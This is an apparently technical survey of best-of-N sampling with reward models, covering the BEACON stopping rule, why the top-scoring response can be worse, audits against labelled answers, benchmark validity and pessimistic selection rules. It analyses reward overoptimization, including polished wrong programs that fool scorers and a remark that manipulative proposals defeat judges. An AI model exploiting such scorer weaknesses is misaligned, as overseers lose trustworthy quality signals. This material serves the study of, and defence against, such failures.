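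### The BEACON stopping rule

BEACON, the stopping method of Wan and colleagues, assumes that the scores for a prompt are normal with unknown mean and standard deviation, and updates its estimates of both after each response. It works as follows:

1. Choose a maximum number of responses n and a cost c per response. The main experiments used n = 32 and c = 0.1.
2. Sample and score three responses, the fewest that allow a prediction without prior information about the prompt.
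3. After k responses, compute the mean score μ, the best score z, and the scale σ of the prediction for the next score. This scale is the standard deviation of the scores so far times √(1 + 1/k).
4. Compute ẑ = (z − μ)/σ, the standardized lead of the best response, and look up the index h for ẑ, k and n in a precomputed table. The index is the cost, in units of σ, at which stopping and continuing are equally good.
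5. Stop and return the best response if h ≤ c/σ or if k = n. Otherwise sample another response and go back to step 3.

Suppose the first three scores are 1, 2 and 3. Then σ = 1.15 and ẑ = 0.87. The predicted next score follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, and a fourth response would raise the best score by 0.46 points on average. This exceeds its cost of 0.1, so BEACON continues. If the scores were 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02, the expected improvement would be 0.009 points and BEACON would stop. It would also stop at −5.02, −5.00 and −4.98, because only differences between scores matter. BEACON can therefore stop as early on a prompt that the model always answers badly as on an easy one.

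The table compares BEACON with best-of-32, both using a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. The mathematics columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the AlpacaEval columns show the percentage of wins against GPT-4's responses.

| Language model | Mathematics, best-of-32 | Mathematics, BEACON | Average samples | AlpacaEval, best-of-32 | AlpacaEval, BEACON | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
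| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4 | 32.8 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2 | 54.0 | 6.5 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5 | 94.8 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 4.0 |

BEACON used 51% to 88% fewer samples than best-of-32 and lost 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Part of this saving comes from using such a large N as the baseline. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per sample, the best fixed N is only 6. In a fairer test, where both methods used the same average number of samples, Wan and colleagues still found higher accuracy and scores with BEACON.

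The cost c controls the trade-off between quality and compute. In one set of tests, raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the average number of samples from 28.4 to 4.1 and accuracy from 54.2% to 47.8%. Wan and colleagues suggest trying several values of c on 50 to 100 prompts and choosing the one at which extra samples begin to add little.

BEACON needs each response's score to determine whether to sample another, so it can take longer than generating 32 responses in parallel. Sampling in batches reduces the delay. With batches of four, the Llama model finished 2.3 times faster than when sampling one response at a time, and the average number of samples rose only from 15.8 to 17.2.

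## Why the highest-scoring response can be worse

Whether the highest-scoring response is good depends on how true quality changes with score rank. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true quality of responses at score rank u.

### From the calibration curve to expected quality

Khalaf and colleagues analysed best-of-N through the winner's score rank, which has density N·u^(N−1). Gui and colleagues built on this and wrote the expected true quality of the selected response as

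V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The formula averages Q over the possible ranks of the winner.

Suppose 40% of responses in the lower half of the reward ranking are correct, as are 80% of those between the median and the 99th percentile, but only 20% of those in the top 1%. The highest-scoring of N sampled responses comes from the lower half with probability 0.5^N and from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

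| N | Winner from the lower half | Winner from the middle band | Winner from the top 1% | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 59% |
| 6 | 2% | 93% | 6% | 76% |
| 64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 6, and from N = 42 onwards the highest-scoring response is correct less often than a random one. Yet the scorer looks useful when comparing pairs of responses, because it ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one 70% of the time.

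The peak comes from two opposing effects of each additional response. A jump in Q at rank u affects the result only if the best response so far lies below u and the new one lies above it, which has probability u^N · (1 − u). In the example, Q jumps up by 0.4 at the median and drops by 0.6 at the 99% quantile. Going from N to N + 1 responses therefore changes the expected accuracy by

0.4 · 0.5^N · 0.5 − 0.6 · 0.99^N · 0.01.

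The gain halves with each additional response, while the loss shrinks by only 1%. The sixth response still adds 0.05 percentage points, but the seventh subtracts 0.25.

For a general calibration curve Q, adding one more response to N changes quality by the integral of u^N · (1 − u) over the increments of Q. This weight is never negative, so quality can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the value of a 100th response depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99% quantile.

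Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, V(N) therefore has at most one peak, and the best N is the first at which another response no longer helps. For other shapes of Q, V(N) can turn more than once, which contradicts a stronger theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true quality. If the top 0.01% of responses in the example were all correct, accuracy would peak at 76% at N = 6, fall to 24% around N = 430, and climb back to 71% by N = 10,000.

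### Three outcomes for independent errors

A simple model of the scorer shows when Q turns down. Suppose the score is the true quality plus a random error that does not depend on quality, and that quality has a lowest and a highest possible value. A very high score can then come from a good response with a large error or from a worse response with an even larger error. Whether Q turns down depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

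Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are correct, and correct responses have quality 1 while incorrect ones have quality 0. A response with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is incorrect. The odds that it is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The table gives the resulting probability that the response is correct for a normal error with standard deviation 1, a Laplace error (two exponential tails back to back) with scale 1, and a Student's t error with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

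| Error | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 98.9% | 99.99% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% | 50% |

With normal errors, the extra unit of error that an incorrect response needs to reach the same score becomes less likely as the score rises, so at high scores only a correct response is plausible. With Laplace errors, the extra unit divides the density by e, so all scores above 1 give the same odds that the response is correct. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no information about quality.

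Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded quality. As N grows, expected quality approaches the best attainable value under normal errors. Under Laplace errors with scale b, it plateaus at the average quality after weighting each response by e^(quality/b). Under heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t, Pareto or lognormal, it returns to the base model's average. The correlation between scores and quality affects how much selection improves quality and when the improvement fades, but not which of the three outcomes occurs.

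Accuracy can start falling back toward the average at a small N. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half of the responses are correct and the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the best N is 11, whether the error has a scale of 1 or 3. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail, and 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom. Accuracy declines slowly after the peak. For three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, their formula gives about 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000.

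If the error is independent and the logarithm of its density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, expected quality never falls as N grows, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and Laplace errors have such densities. If an error has a smooth, positive density whose logarithm is not concave, there are always two quality levels for which Q falls somewhere.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a 2023 essay by Thomas and Kwa, gives a similar intuition for quality without an upper limit. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. A normal draw at least four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. So if quality and error are both normal, a very high total most likely comes from a fairly large amount of each. If both are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes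 from one huge value of either quality or error, and if the error has the heavier tail, the huge value is almost always the error.

Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about keeping only the responses that score above a threshold, both assuming that the error in the score is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the kept responses approaches the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, their average quality grows without limit.

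### Errors that depend on quality

One commenter on the essay objected to the word "catastrophic", because returning to the base average only undoes the benefit of selection. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the term from "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that under independence nothing worse can happen. Another commenter disputed the independence assumption. A capable person can usually judge a proposal accurately, but skilled manipulation in the proposal can make that judgment completely unreliable, and the error is largest for some of the worst proposals. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence.

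If errors are larger for bad responses, even normal errors can push expected quality below the base average. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal and its standard deviation depends on quality, expected quality approaches the quality level with the largest standard deviation, provided that only one level has it. The reason is visible in the logarithm of the density at score s for a response with quality r and error standard deviation σ:

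−(s − r)²/(2σ²) − log σ + constant.

For very large s, the dominant term is −s²/(2σ²), which contains σ but not r. This term is least negative when σ is largest, so an extreme score most likely came from the kind of response that the scorer scores most erratically. Quality, r, affects the smaller term s·r/σ², which determines the most likely kind of response when σ is the same for all responses.

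For example, suppose the score is quality × (1 + e), where e is a normally distributed error and quality ranges from −2 to 1. The worst responses then have the largest scoring errors, so the expected quality of the highest-scoring response approaches −2 as the number of samples, N, grows. Quality can fall even when the scorer is accurate on average. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, it fell at large N although the scorer ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

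Making the scorer more accurate on good responses can even make selection worse. A comment on the essay considers quality that follows a standard normal distribution, and an error with variance 4. If the error applies to every response, the expected quality of responses above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is instead removed for all responses more than one standard deviation from the average, including the best ones, the extreme scores come almost entirely from middling responses, and expected quality approaches a limit. The comment puts this limit at 0, the average, but it is actually 1, because the best of the middling responses need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score.

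### The contest between correct and incorrect responses

When every answer is either right or wrong, one can compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses directly, without a model of errors, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* does. If a fraction p of responses is correct, N samples contain about Np correct responses and N(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-N returns a correct answer if the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones.

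Two comparisons determine the pattern as N grows. Let q be the chance that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. Best-of-2 is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p when q is above 1/2. The first step therefore depends on ordinary comparisons, while the result for large N depends on which group has the longer upper tail. For normal scores with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw for correct and incorrect responses, this gives four patterns:

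| Accuracy from N = 1 to N = 2 | Limit for large N | Typical pattern | Condition for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100% | Steady improvement | μc > μw and σc ≥ σw |
| Falls | 100% | Decline, then recovery | μc < μw and σc > σw |
| Rises | 0% | Improvement, then decline | μc > μw and σc < σw |
| Falls | 0% | Steady decline | μc < μw and σc ≤ σw |

Khalaf and colleagues describe the same four patterns and call the second "reward grokking". The third, overoptimization, can occur without a heavy tail, as long as incorrect responses score lower on average than correct ones and their scores vary more.

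The paper estimates when the incorrect responses catch up. The highest of N normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log N). Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for N gives

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If correct responses have a mean score of 1, incorrect responses have a mean of 0, and σc = 1, the crossover is about 7 for σw = 1.5 and about 268,000 for σw = 1.2. Because the crossover is so sensitive to the spread of incorrect scores, small errors in estimating the standard deviations make the result useless.

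The crossover is also only a leading-order scale and differs from the N with the highest accuracy. The paper notes this, although it reports good agreement between the two in its simulations. Integrating the two normal distributions numerically, with half of the responses correct, shows how far apart they can be:

| σw | Crossover N* | Best N | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at the crossover |
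|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 64% |
| 1.2 | 268,000 | about 100 | 78% | 62% |

In the second case, sampling up to the crossover would use over 2,000 times too many responses and lose 16 percentage points. The lead of the correct responses shrinks as N grows, but so does the random variation in each group's highest score. These two effects balance long before the lead is gone. A refined formula, which replaces N with Np for correct responses and N(1 − p) for incorrect ones, barely changed the accuracy of the paper's stopping rule.

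Real reward models often meet the theoretical condition for overoptimization. Incorrect answers had a higher score variance than correct ones in 16 of the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset. When problems were considered individually, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the larger spread in 71% of cases. The paper takes these results as a sign that overoptimization is common.

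That inference is weak because most of the score distributions in the study have a longer tail on the low side, so incorrect answers could vary more without reaching higher scores. Accuracy over all problems also kept rising between N = 32 and N = 8,192 for four of the reward models. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, for example, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. Accuracy on some problems may still start to fall within this range, and on others beyond it.

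### Defects that a small N hides

A scorer can work well at every N that anyone has tried and still fail at a larger one. Suppose two calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of ranks. Best-of-N can give different results for them only if the winner comes from that region, so the difference in expected quality is at most

(highest quality − lowest quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N).

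For a defect confined to the top 0.1% of ranks, the limit is 3% of the quality range at N = 32, 63% at N = 1,000, and almost the whole range at N = 10,000. The defect would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test, since only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a response from the top 0.1%.

The same happens when the scorer has rare faults. Suppose its error is normally distributed for most responses but heavy-tailed for a small random fraction. Gui and colleagues prove that as the number of samples N grows, the expected quality of the highest-scoring response eventually returns to the base average, however small that fraction is. Nearly all extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors. Halving the fraction only doubles the range of N over which the fault is guaranteed to have almost no effect.

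For any pool size and any tolerance, Gui and colleagues construct a second calibration curve whose results match the first within that tolerance up to that size, but whose expected quality returns to the average at larger sizes. A pool with known answers therefore cannot show that quality will keep rising beyond the pool's size.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle the matter

For answers that are right or wrong, Bayes' rule gives the calibration curve without any assumption about errors. The odds that a response with score s is correct are

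p · f_c(s) / ((1 − p) · f_w(s)),

where f_c and f_w are the score densities of correct and incorrect responses. The histogram shows only the sum p · f_c(s) + (1 − p) · f_w(s), and many different pairs of densities add up to the same sum.

In the earlier example with σw = 1.5, half of the scores come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and half from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Best-of-1,000 returns a correct answer about 21% of the time if the first group of responses is the correct one and about 79% of the time if the second is, even though the histogram, the tail and the expected maximum are the same in both cases.

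Both groups in this example have normally distributed scores, so best-of-N can fail even when the score distribution is light-tailed. It can also work well when the distribution is heavy-tailed. Suppose half the responses are correct and their scores exceed t with probability 1/t², while scores of incorrect responses exceed t with probability 1/t³. The combined distribution is heavy-tailed, but 99% of responses that score above 100 are correct, and best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows.

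The tail of the score distribution is more informative if the error is independent of quality. A heavy-tailed error then always produces heavy-tailed scores, because a response of ordinary quality with a huge error gets a huge score. Light-tailed scores would therefore rule out the return to the base average. Kwa and colleagues call light-tailed scores a strong indication of light-tailed errors. They add that quality and error could both be heavy-tailed and still have a light-tailed sum, though they consider this unusual. But independence is an assumption that we can't test by plotting the scores.

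Gui and colleagues recommend a log-survival plot of the reward scores of low-quality responses only, which requires first identifying those responses. If errors are independent, a curve that keeps getting steeper indicates that the highest-scoring response will keep improving as more are sampled. A straight line indicates a plateau, and a flattening curve indicates an eventual return to average quality.

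## Testing the top scores against known answers

Labelling a pool of responses as correct or incorrect shows directly whether the highest-scoring ones can be trusted. Gui and colleagues turned this check into an audit that also recommends a cap on N. The audit needs a label for every response, so it suits tasks with an automatic checker, such as mathematics and programming.

### The audit step by step

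1. Sample the same number of responses, m, to every prompt and label each one.
2. Sort the responses to each prompt by score. If several tie, give each of them the average label of the tied group.
3. Average the labels at each position across prompts. This estimates the calibration curve Q(u).
4. Compute the top-score excess, which is the accuracy of the top slice minus the accuracy of all responses. In pools of 32, the top slice is the four highest-scoring responses.
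5. Split the prompts into two halves. If the excess is negative in the first half, find the N with the highest best-of-N accuracy there and use it as the cap. Otherwise keep N = m.
6. On the second half, compare the accuracy at the cap with the accuracy at N = m. Then swap the halves and repeat.

Best-of-N accuracy is a weighted average of the correctness labels. It uses the same weights as the expected maximum score, C(j − 1, N − 1)/C(m, N).

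Suppose a pool has eight responses to each of eight prompts, and the top slice is the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The table shows the labels for the four prompts in the first half, where 1 means correct, and the averages for both halves.

| Position by score | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
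| Prompt B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, first half | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average, second half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the first half, 47% of all responses are correct but only 25% of the highest-scoring ones, so the excess is −0.22. Applying the weights to the two rows of averages gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

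| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 47% | 59% | 53% | 25% |
| Second half | 50% | 61% | 62% | 50% |

The cap is therefore N = 2. It improves accuracy over N = 8 by 34 percentage points in the first half but by only 11 in the second. The 11-point figure is the fair estimate, since the 34-point figure comes from the same prompts used to choose the cap. A real audit needs hundreds of prompts, because with four in each half, changing one label in the last column moves the accuracy at N = 8 by 25 points.

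### Tests on simulated scores

Gui and colleagues first simulated pools of responses with known scoring errors. Quality was uniformly distributed with a standard deviation of 1. They combined nine kinds of scoring error with six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, and simulated 20,000 pools of 512 responses for each of the 54 settings. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear after allowing for having located the peak on the same curve.

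| Error | Settings | Quality of the selected response up to N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | Rises |
| Normal, with a spread proportional to the size of the quality value | 6 | Rises |
| Student's t, 30 degrees of freedom | 6 | Rises |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 | No clear downturn |
| Laplace | 6 | No clear downturn, mostly a plateau |
| Student's t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | 24 | Downturn in every setting |

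Overall, 24 curves turned down, 20 rose, and 10 levelled off or peaked without a clear decline. This agrees with the theory, but the settings with 10 and 30 degrees of freedom show that a limited range of N can mislead. The errors in those settings are also heavy-tailed, so quality must eventually return to the base average. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining gain shrinks roughly like N^(−1/ν). At N = 512 this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30.

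A more accurate scorer delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Downturns were also more common when responses were either right or wrong (28 of the 54 settings) than when quality was normally distributed (17).

In another 12 settings, the errors were normally distributed and their size depended on quality. When good responses had larger errors, the curve was highest at N = 512 in all six settings. When bad responses had larger errors, four of the six curves began to fall. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations, which is more than the distance from the average to the best possible quality, so selection ended up worse than choosing at random.

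These simulations confirm that the formulas work when their assumptions hold. They give no information about what errors real reward models make.

### Mathematics answers scored without the question

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and scoring method, only one had a statistically clear downturn, which occurred when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions.

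When the researchers removed the question, the reward model also received the answer as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. To separate the effects of these two changes, they added two controls that kept the answer in the assistant's role. One replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

| Reward model | Input | Pairs ordered correctly | Excess in the top 1% | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
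|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Question and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer only | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Question masked | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Wrong question | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 81% | +0.084 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 80% | +0.101 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question masked | 79% | +0.089 | 256 | none |
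| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Wrong question | 64% | +0.005 | 8 | 0.023 |

The loss of 0.060, with a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.088, is the only one in the table clearly above zero. Masking the question removed the same information but caused no clear decline, so missing information alone does not explain the failure. The change of role is a plausible cause, but no test moved the answer into the user's message while keeping the question, so the failure may require both the role change and the missing question. Skywork handled answers without questions well, so the failure also depends on the reward model.

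Tulu's highest-scoring 1% of answers contained a boxed final answer 8 percentage points more often than the rest when the question was included, but 3 points less often when the question was left out. The checker reads the boxed answer, so some of the lost accuracy may come from missing boxes rather than wrong mathematics. The top answers were also slightly shorter than the rest, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers.

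### Thirteen reward models on public data

A broader test used a public dataset from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). It contains 32 responses to each prompt, with automatic correctness labels, for five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python problems. Four language models wrote the responses. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Their plots already showed many reward models overoptimizing on the Python problems.

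Gui and colleagues audited 13 learned reward models on each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 model-task pairings. The top-score excess was negative in six pairings, all on the Python problems.

| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Top-score excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 | Held-out gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
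| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Four of the six reward models ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and with these models a random response (N = 1) was more accurate than best-of-N at any larger N. This is a more basic failure than that of a good scorer that makes errors only among the highest-scoring responses. Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy after a peak above N = 1. The gains from the cap for Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B, Nemotron-340B and Eurus-7B remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

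The caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 pairings compared with best-of-32, and almost all of that gain came from the six pairings in the table. A softer rule, which favours high ranks but doesn't always pick the top response, gained about as much.

The wrong programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to parse as valid Python, and more likely to begin the function with a comment describing it. They were 13 percentage points less likely to include examples or tests. These are correlations, so they do not show which features the reward models responded to.

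The result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the excess was +0.130 on programs from Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive excess for some language models and a negative one for others. An audit should therefore use responses from the language model that will be deployed, since a cap estimated for one model may be wrong for another.

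### Predicting where a cap helps

Each pairing provides two tests, one for each half of the prompts, for a total of 130. The cap clearly raised accuracy on the held-out half in nine of them, eight on the Python problems and one on the science questions. Gui and colleagues compared three ways of predicting these nine cases from the other half of the prompts. The ROC AUC is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a random case where the cap helped than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

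| Predictor | Labels needed | ROC AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative top-score excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low accuracy at ordering pairs | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The top-score excess and ordinary accuracy are practically tied. Pairing each of the nine positive cases with each of the 121 negative cases gives 1,089 pairs, and the top-score excess ordered only about a dozen more of them correctly than accuracy did. On this data, a team that did not use best-of-N with scorers near or below 50% accuracy would have avoided most of the damage.

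Despite the tie, ordinary accuracy is not always enough. Without the question, Tulu ordered 58% of pairs correctly on MATH-500 and 57% on GSM8K, but accuracy fell after the peak by 0.060 on MATH-500 and by only 0.002 on GSM8K. Ordinary accuracy also doesn't show which N to use, whereas the labelled pool gives the whole curve. Both measures need the same labels, so there is little reason not to compute both.

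The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without labels, failed as a predictor. Its interval includes 0.5, so the data are compatible with no predictive value, and the estimate runs opposite to the expectation that a wide spread is dangerous. Spread is only one measure of shape, and a better one might predict more accurately on a particular set of reward models, though pools of 32 are too small to estimate the tail's shape parameter ξ. But no measure of shape can be reliable without further assumptions, because the histogram does not show which responses are correct.

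### How far the audit reaches

The near-perfect AUC may not carry over to other tasks, because there are only nine positive cases and they are not independent. The reward models scored the same responses, and eight of the nine cases come from one task. The choice of the top four responses matters less. Using the top two gave an AUC of 0.972 and using the top eight gave 0.976, although with eight the excess for Eurus-7B became slightly positive.

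The top four of 32 responses cover the top 12.5% of scores, the range that matters most when N is around 8. The excess could be positive even if there is a defect in the top 1%, so a good result at N = 32 doesn't justify using N = 1,000.

Even within the pool's range, choosing N from a measured curve is risky, because the highest point is partly luck. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied how many answers it takes to guarantee the accuracy of the whole curve. On 100 general-knowledge and reasoning questions, a standard method needed 192,000 answers to be within 3.1 percentage points at every N up to 64, with 95% confidence. Their own method needed 79,133, or about 790 per question. The guarantee covers only those 100 questions. New questions add more error, since about three quarters of the variance in correctness at N = 64 came from differences between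 questions.

Some of this sampling is unavoidable. Suppose one answer in 700 is wrong but outscores all the others. Such an answer would appear among 64 samples about 9% of the time and could lower accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, so any valid guarantee requires enough answers to rule it out. Bootstrapping the answers within each question requires fewer. In 925 runs, the resulting 95% band missed some part of the true curve 58 times, or 6.3%, slightly above the intended 5%. The bootstrap is therefore a reasonable rough check, though it offers no guarantee.

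Measuring the best-of-N curve requires labels for only a few of the sampled answers. With 64 answers in random order, best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of the first N, which is always an answer that outscored all those before it. Only these record answers need labels. The k-th answer is a record with probability 1/k, so the 64 answers contain fewer than five records on average. This makes it practical to measure the curve with expert graders, although the top-score excess still requires labels for the top slice and a sample of the rest.

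### Benchmarks as a substitute

Someone without a labelled pool might rely on a published benchmark of reward models instead. The strongest evidence for doing so comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also had 113 reward models select the best of 16 responses from one language model on seven tasks. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated with their average best-of-16 results at 0.87. Scores on the factuality questions correlated most closely with the results overall, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

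The 113 reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among the top ten. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculated how much a choice based on a given correlation can lose in the worst case. With 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 allows the largest possible loss, because one badly misjudged candidate hardly changes the correlation but could be the one picked. Such a loss is unlikely, but a correlation of 0.87 does not rule it out for the top-ranked reward model.

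How well a benchmark predicts overoptimization depends strongly on its design. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far 14 reward models overoptimized in best-of-N on MATH-500, with N up to 1,024, and checked how well 16 benchmark designs predicted the results. A design that compared one human solution with one wrong answer from an unaligned GPT-4 explained only 1–3% of the variation between reward models. The human solutions were much shorter than the machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length rather than correctness. A design that compared three correct with three incorrect answers from various models, and required every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one, explained 84–94%.

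A correlation calculated across prompts can also overstate how well a judge selects among responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Selecting the highest-rated response achieved 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. One reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so two thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses at a time, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although the test included some deliberately easy pairs.

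Benchmarks for personal preferences are much worse at predicting best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results, and 0.09 for two alternative benchmarks. A benchmark can help to shortlist reward models for a similar task, but finding the N at which a particular reward model starts to select worse responses requires a labelled pool.

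## Selection rules for unreliable top scores

One can use labelled answers to cap N, but best-of-N still returns the highest-scoring response sampled. Other rules choose among several high-scoring responses, or stop sampling when the scores appear unreliable. These rules differ in what they require and in how much a single extreme score can affect the result.

### Exponential and linear weights

Soft best-of-N samples N responses and then draws one of them at random, with weights

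w_i = e^(s_i/λ),

where s_i is the score of response i. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large λ gives a random response. Khalaf and colleagues write the weight as e^(λs), so their λ is the inverse of the one used here. With many samples, the rule approximates the distribution that maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed InferenceTimePessimism, whose weights grow only linearly with the score:

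w_i = max(0, (s_i − c)/β).

The user chooses β, and the algorithm finds the threshold c at which the weights average 1. This rule replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is half the average squared relative change in a response's probability. Because the change is squared, large increases in probability carry a disproportionately large penalty.

Suppose five responses score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and λ = β = 3. The threshold c is then 1.

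| Score | Best-of-5 | Exponential weights | Linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% | 60% |

The linear rule is slightly less likely to select the extreme response. But if that response scored 30, both rules would select it almost every time. Linear weights give little protection in a pool of five because each response makes up a fifth of it.

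In a larger pool, the two rules differ much more. With 250 responses at each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and one at 30, exponential weights select the extreme response 90% of the time and linear weights 1% of the time. Pessimism therefore protects against high scores that are rare in a large pool, but it helps much less if a tenth of the responses exploit the scorer.

### The cost and results of InferenceTimePessimism

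The full algorithm uses the first N responses only to find c. It then samples new responses, accepts each with probability w/M, and returns the first one accepted. Here M = (R − c)/β is the weight of a response with the maximum possible score R, so the user has to know or assume a maximum. The algorithm needs R/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor, while the same procedure with exponential weights can need about e^(R/λ). If R/β and R/λ are both 10, that is about 10 samples compared with 22,000, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

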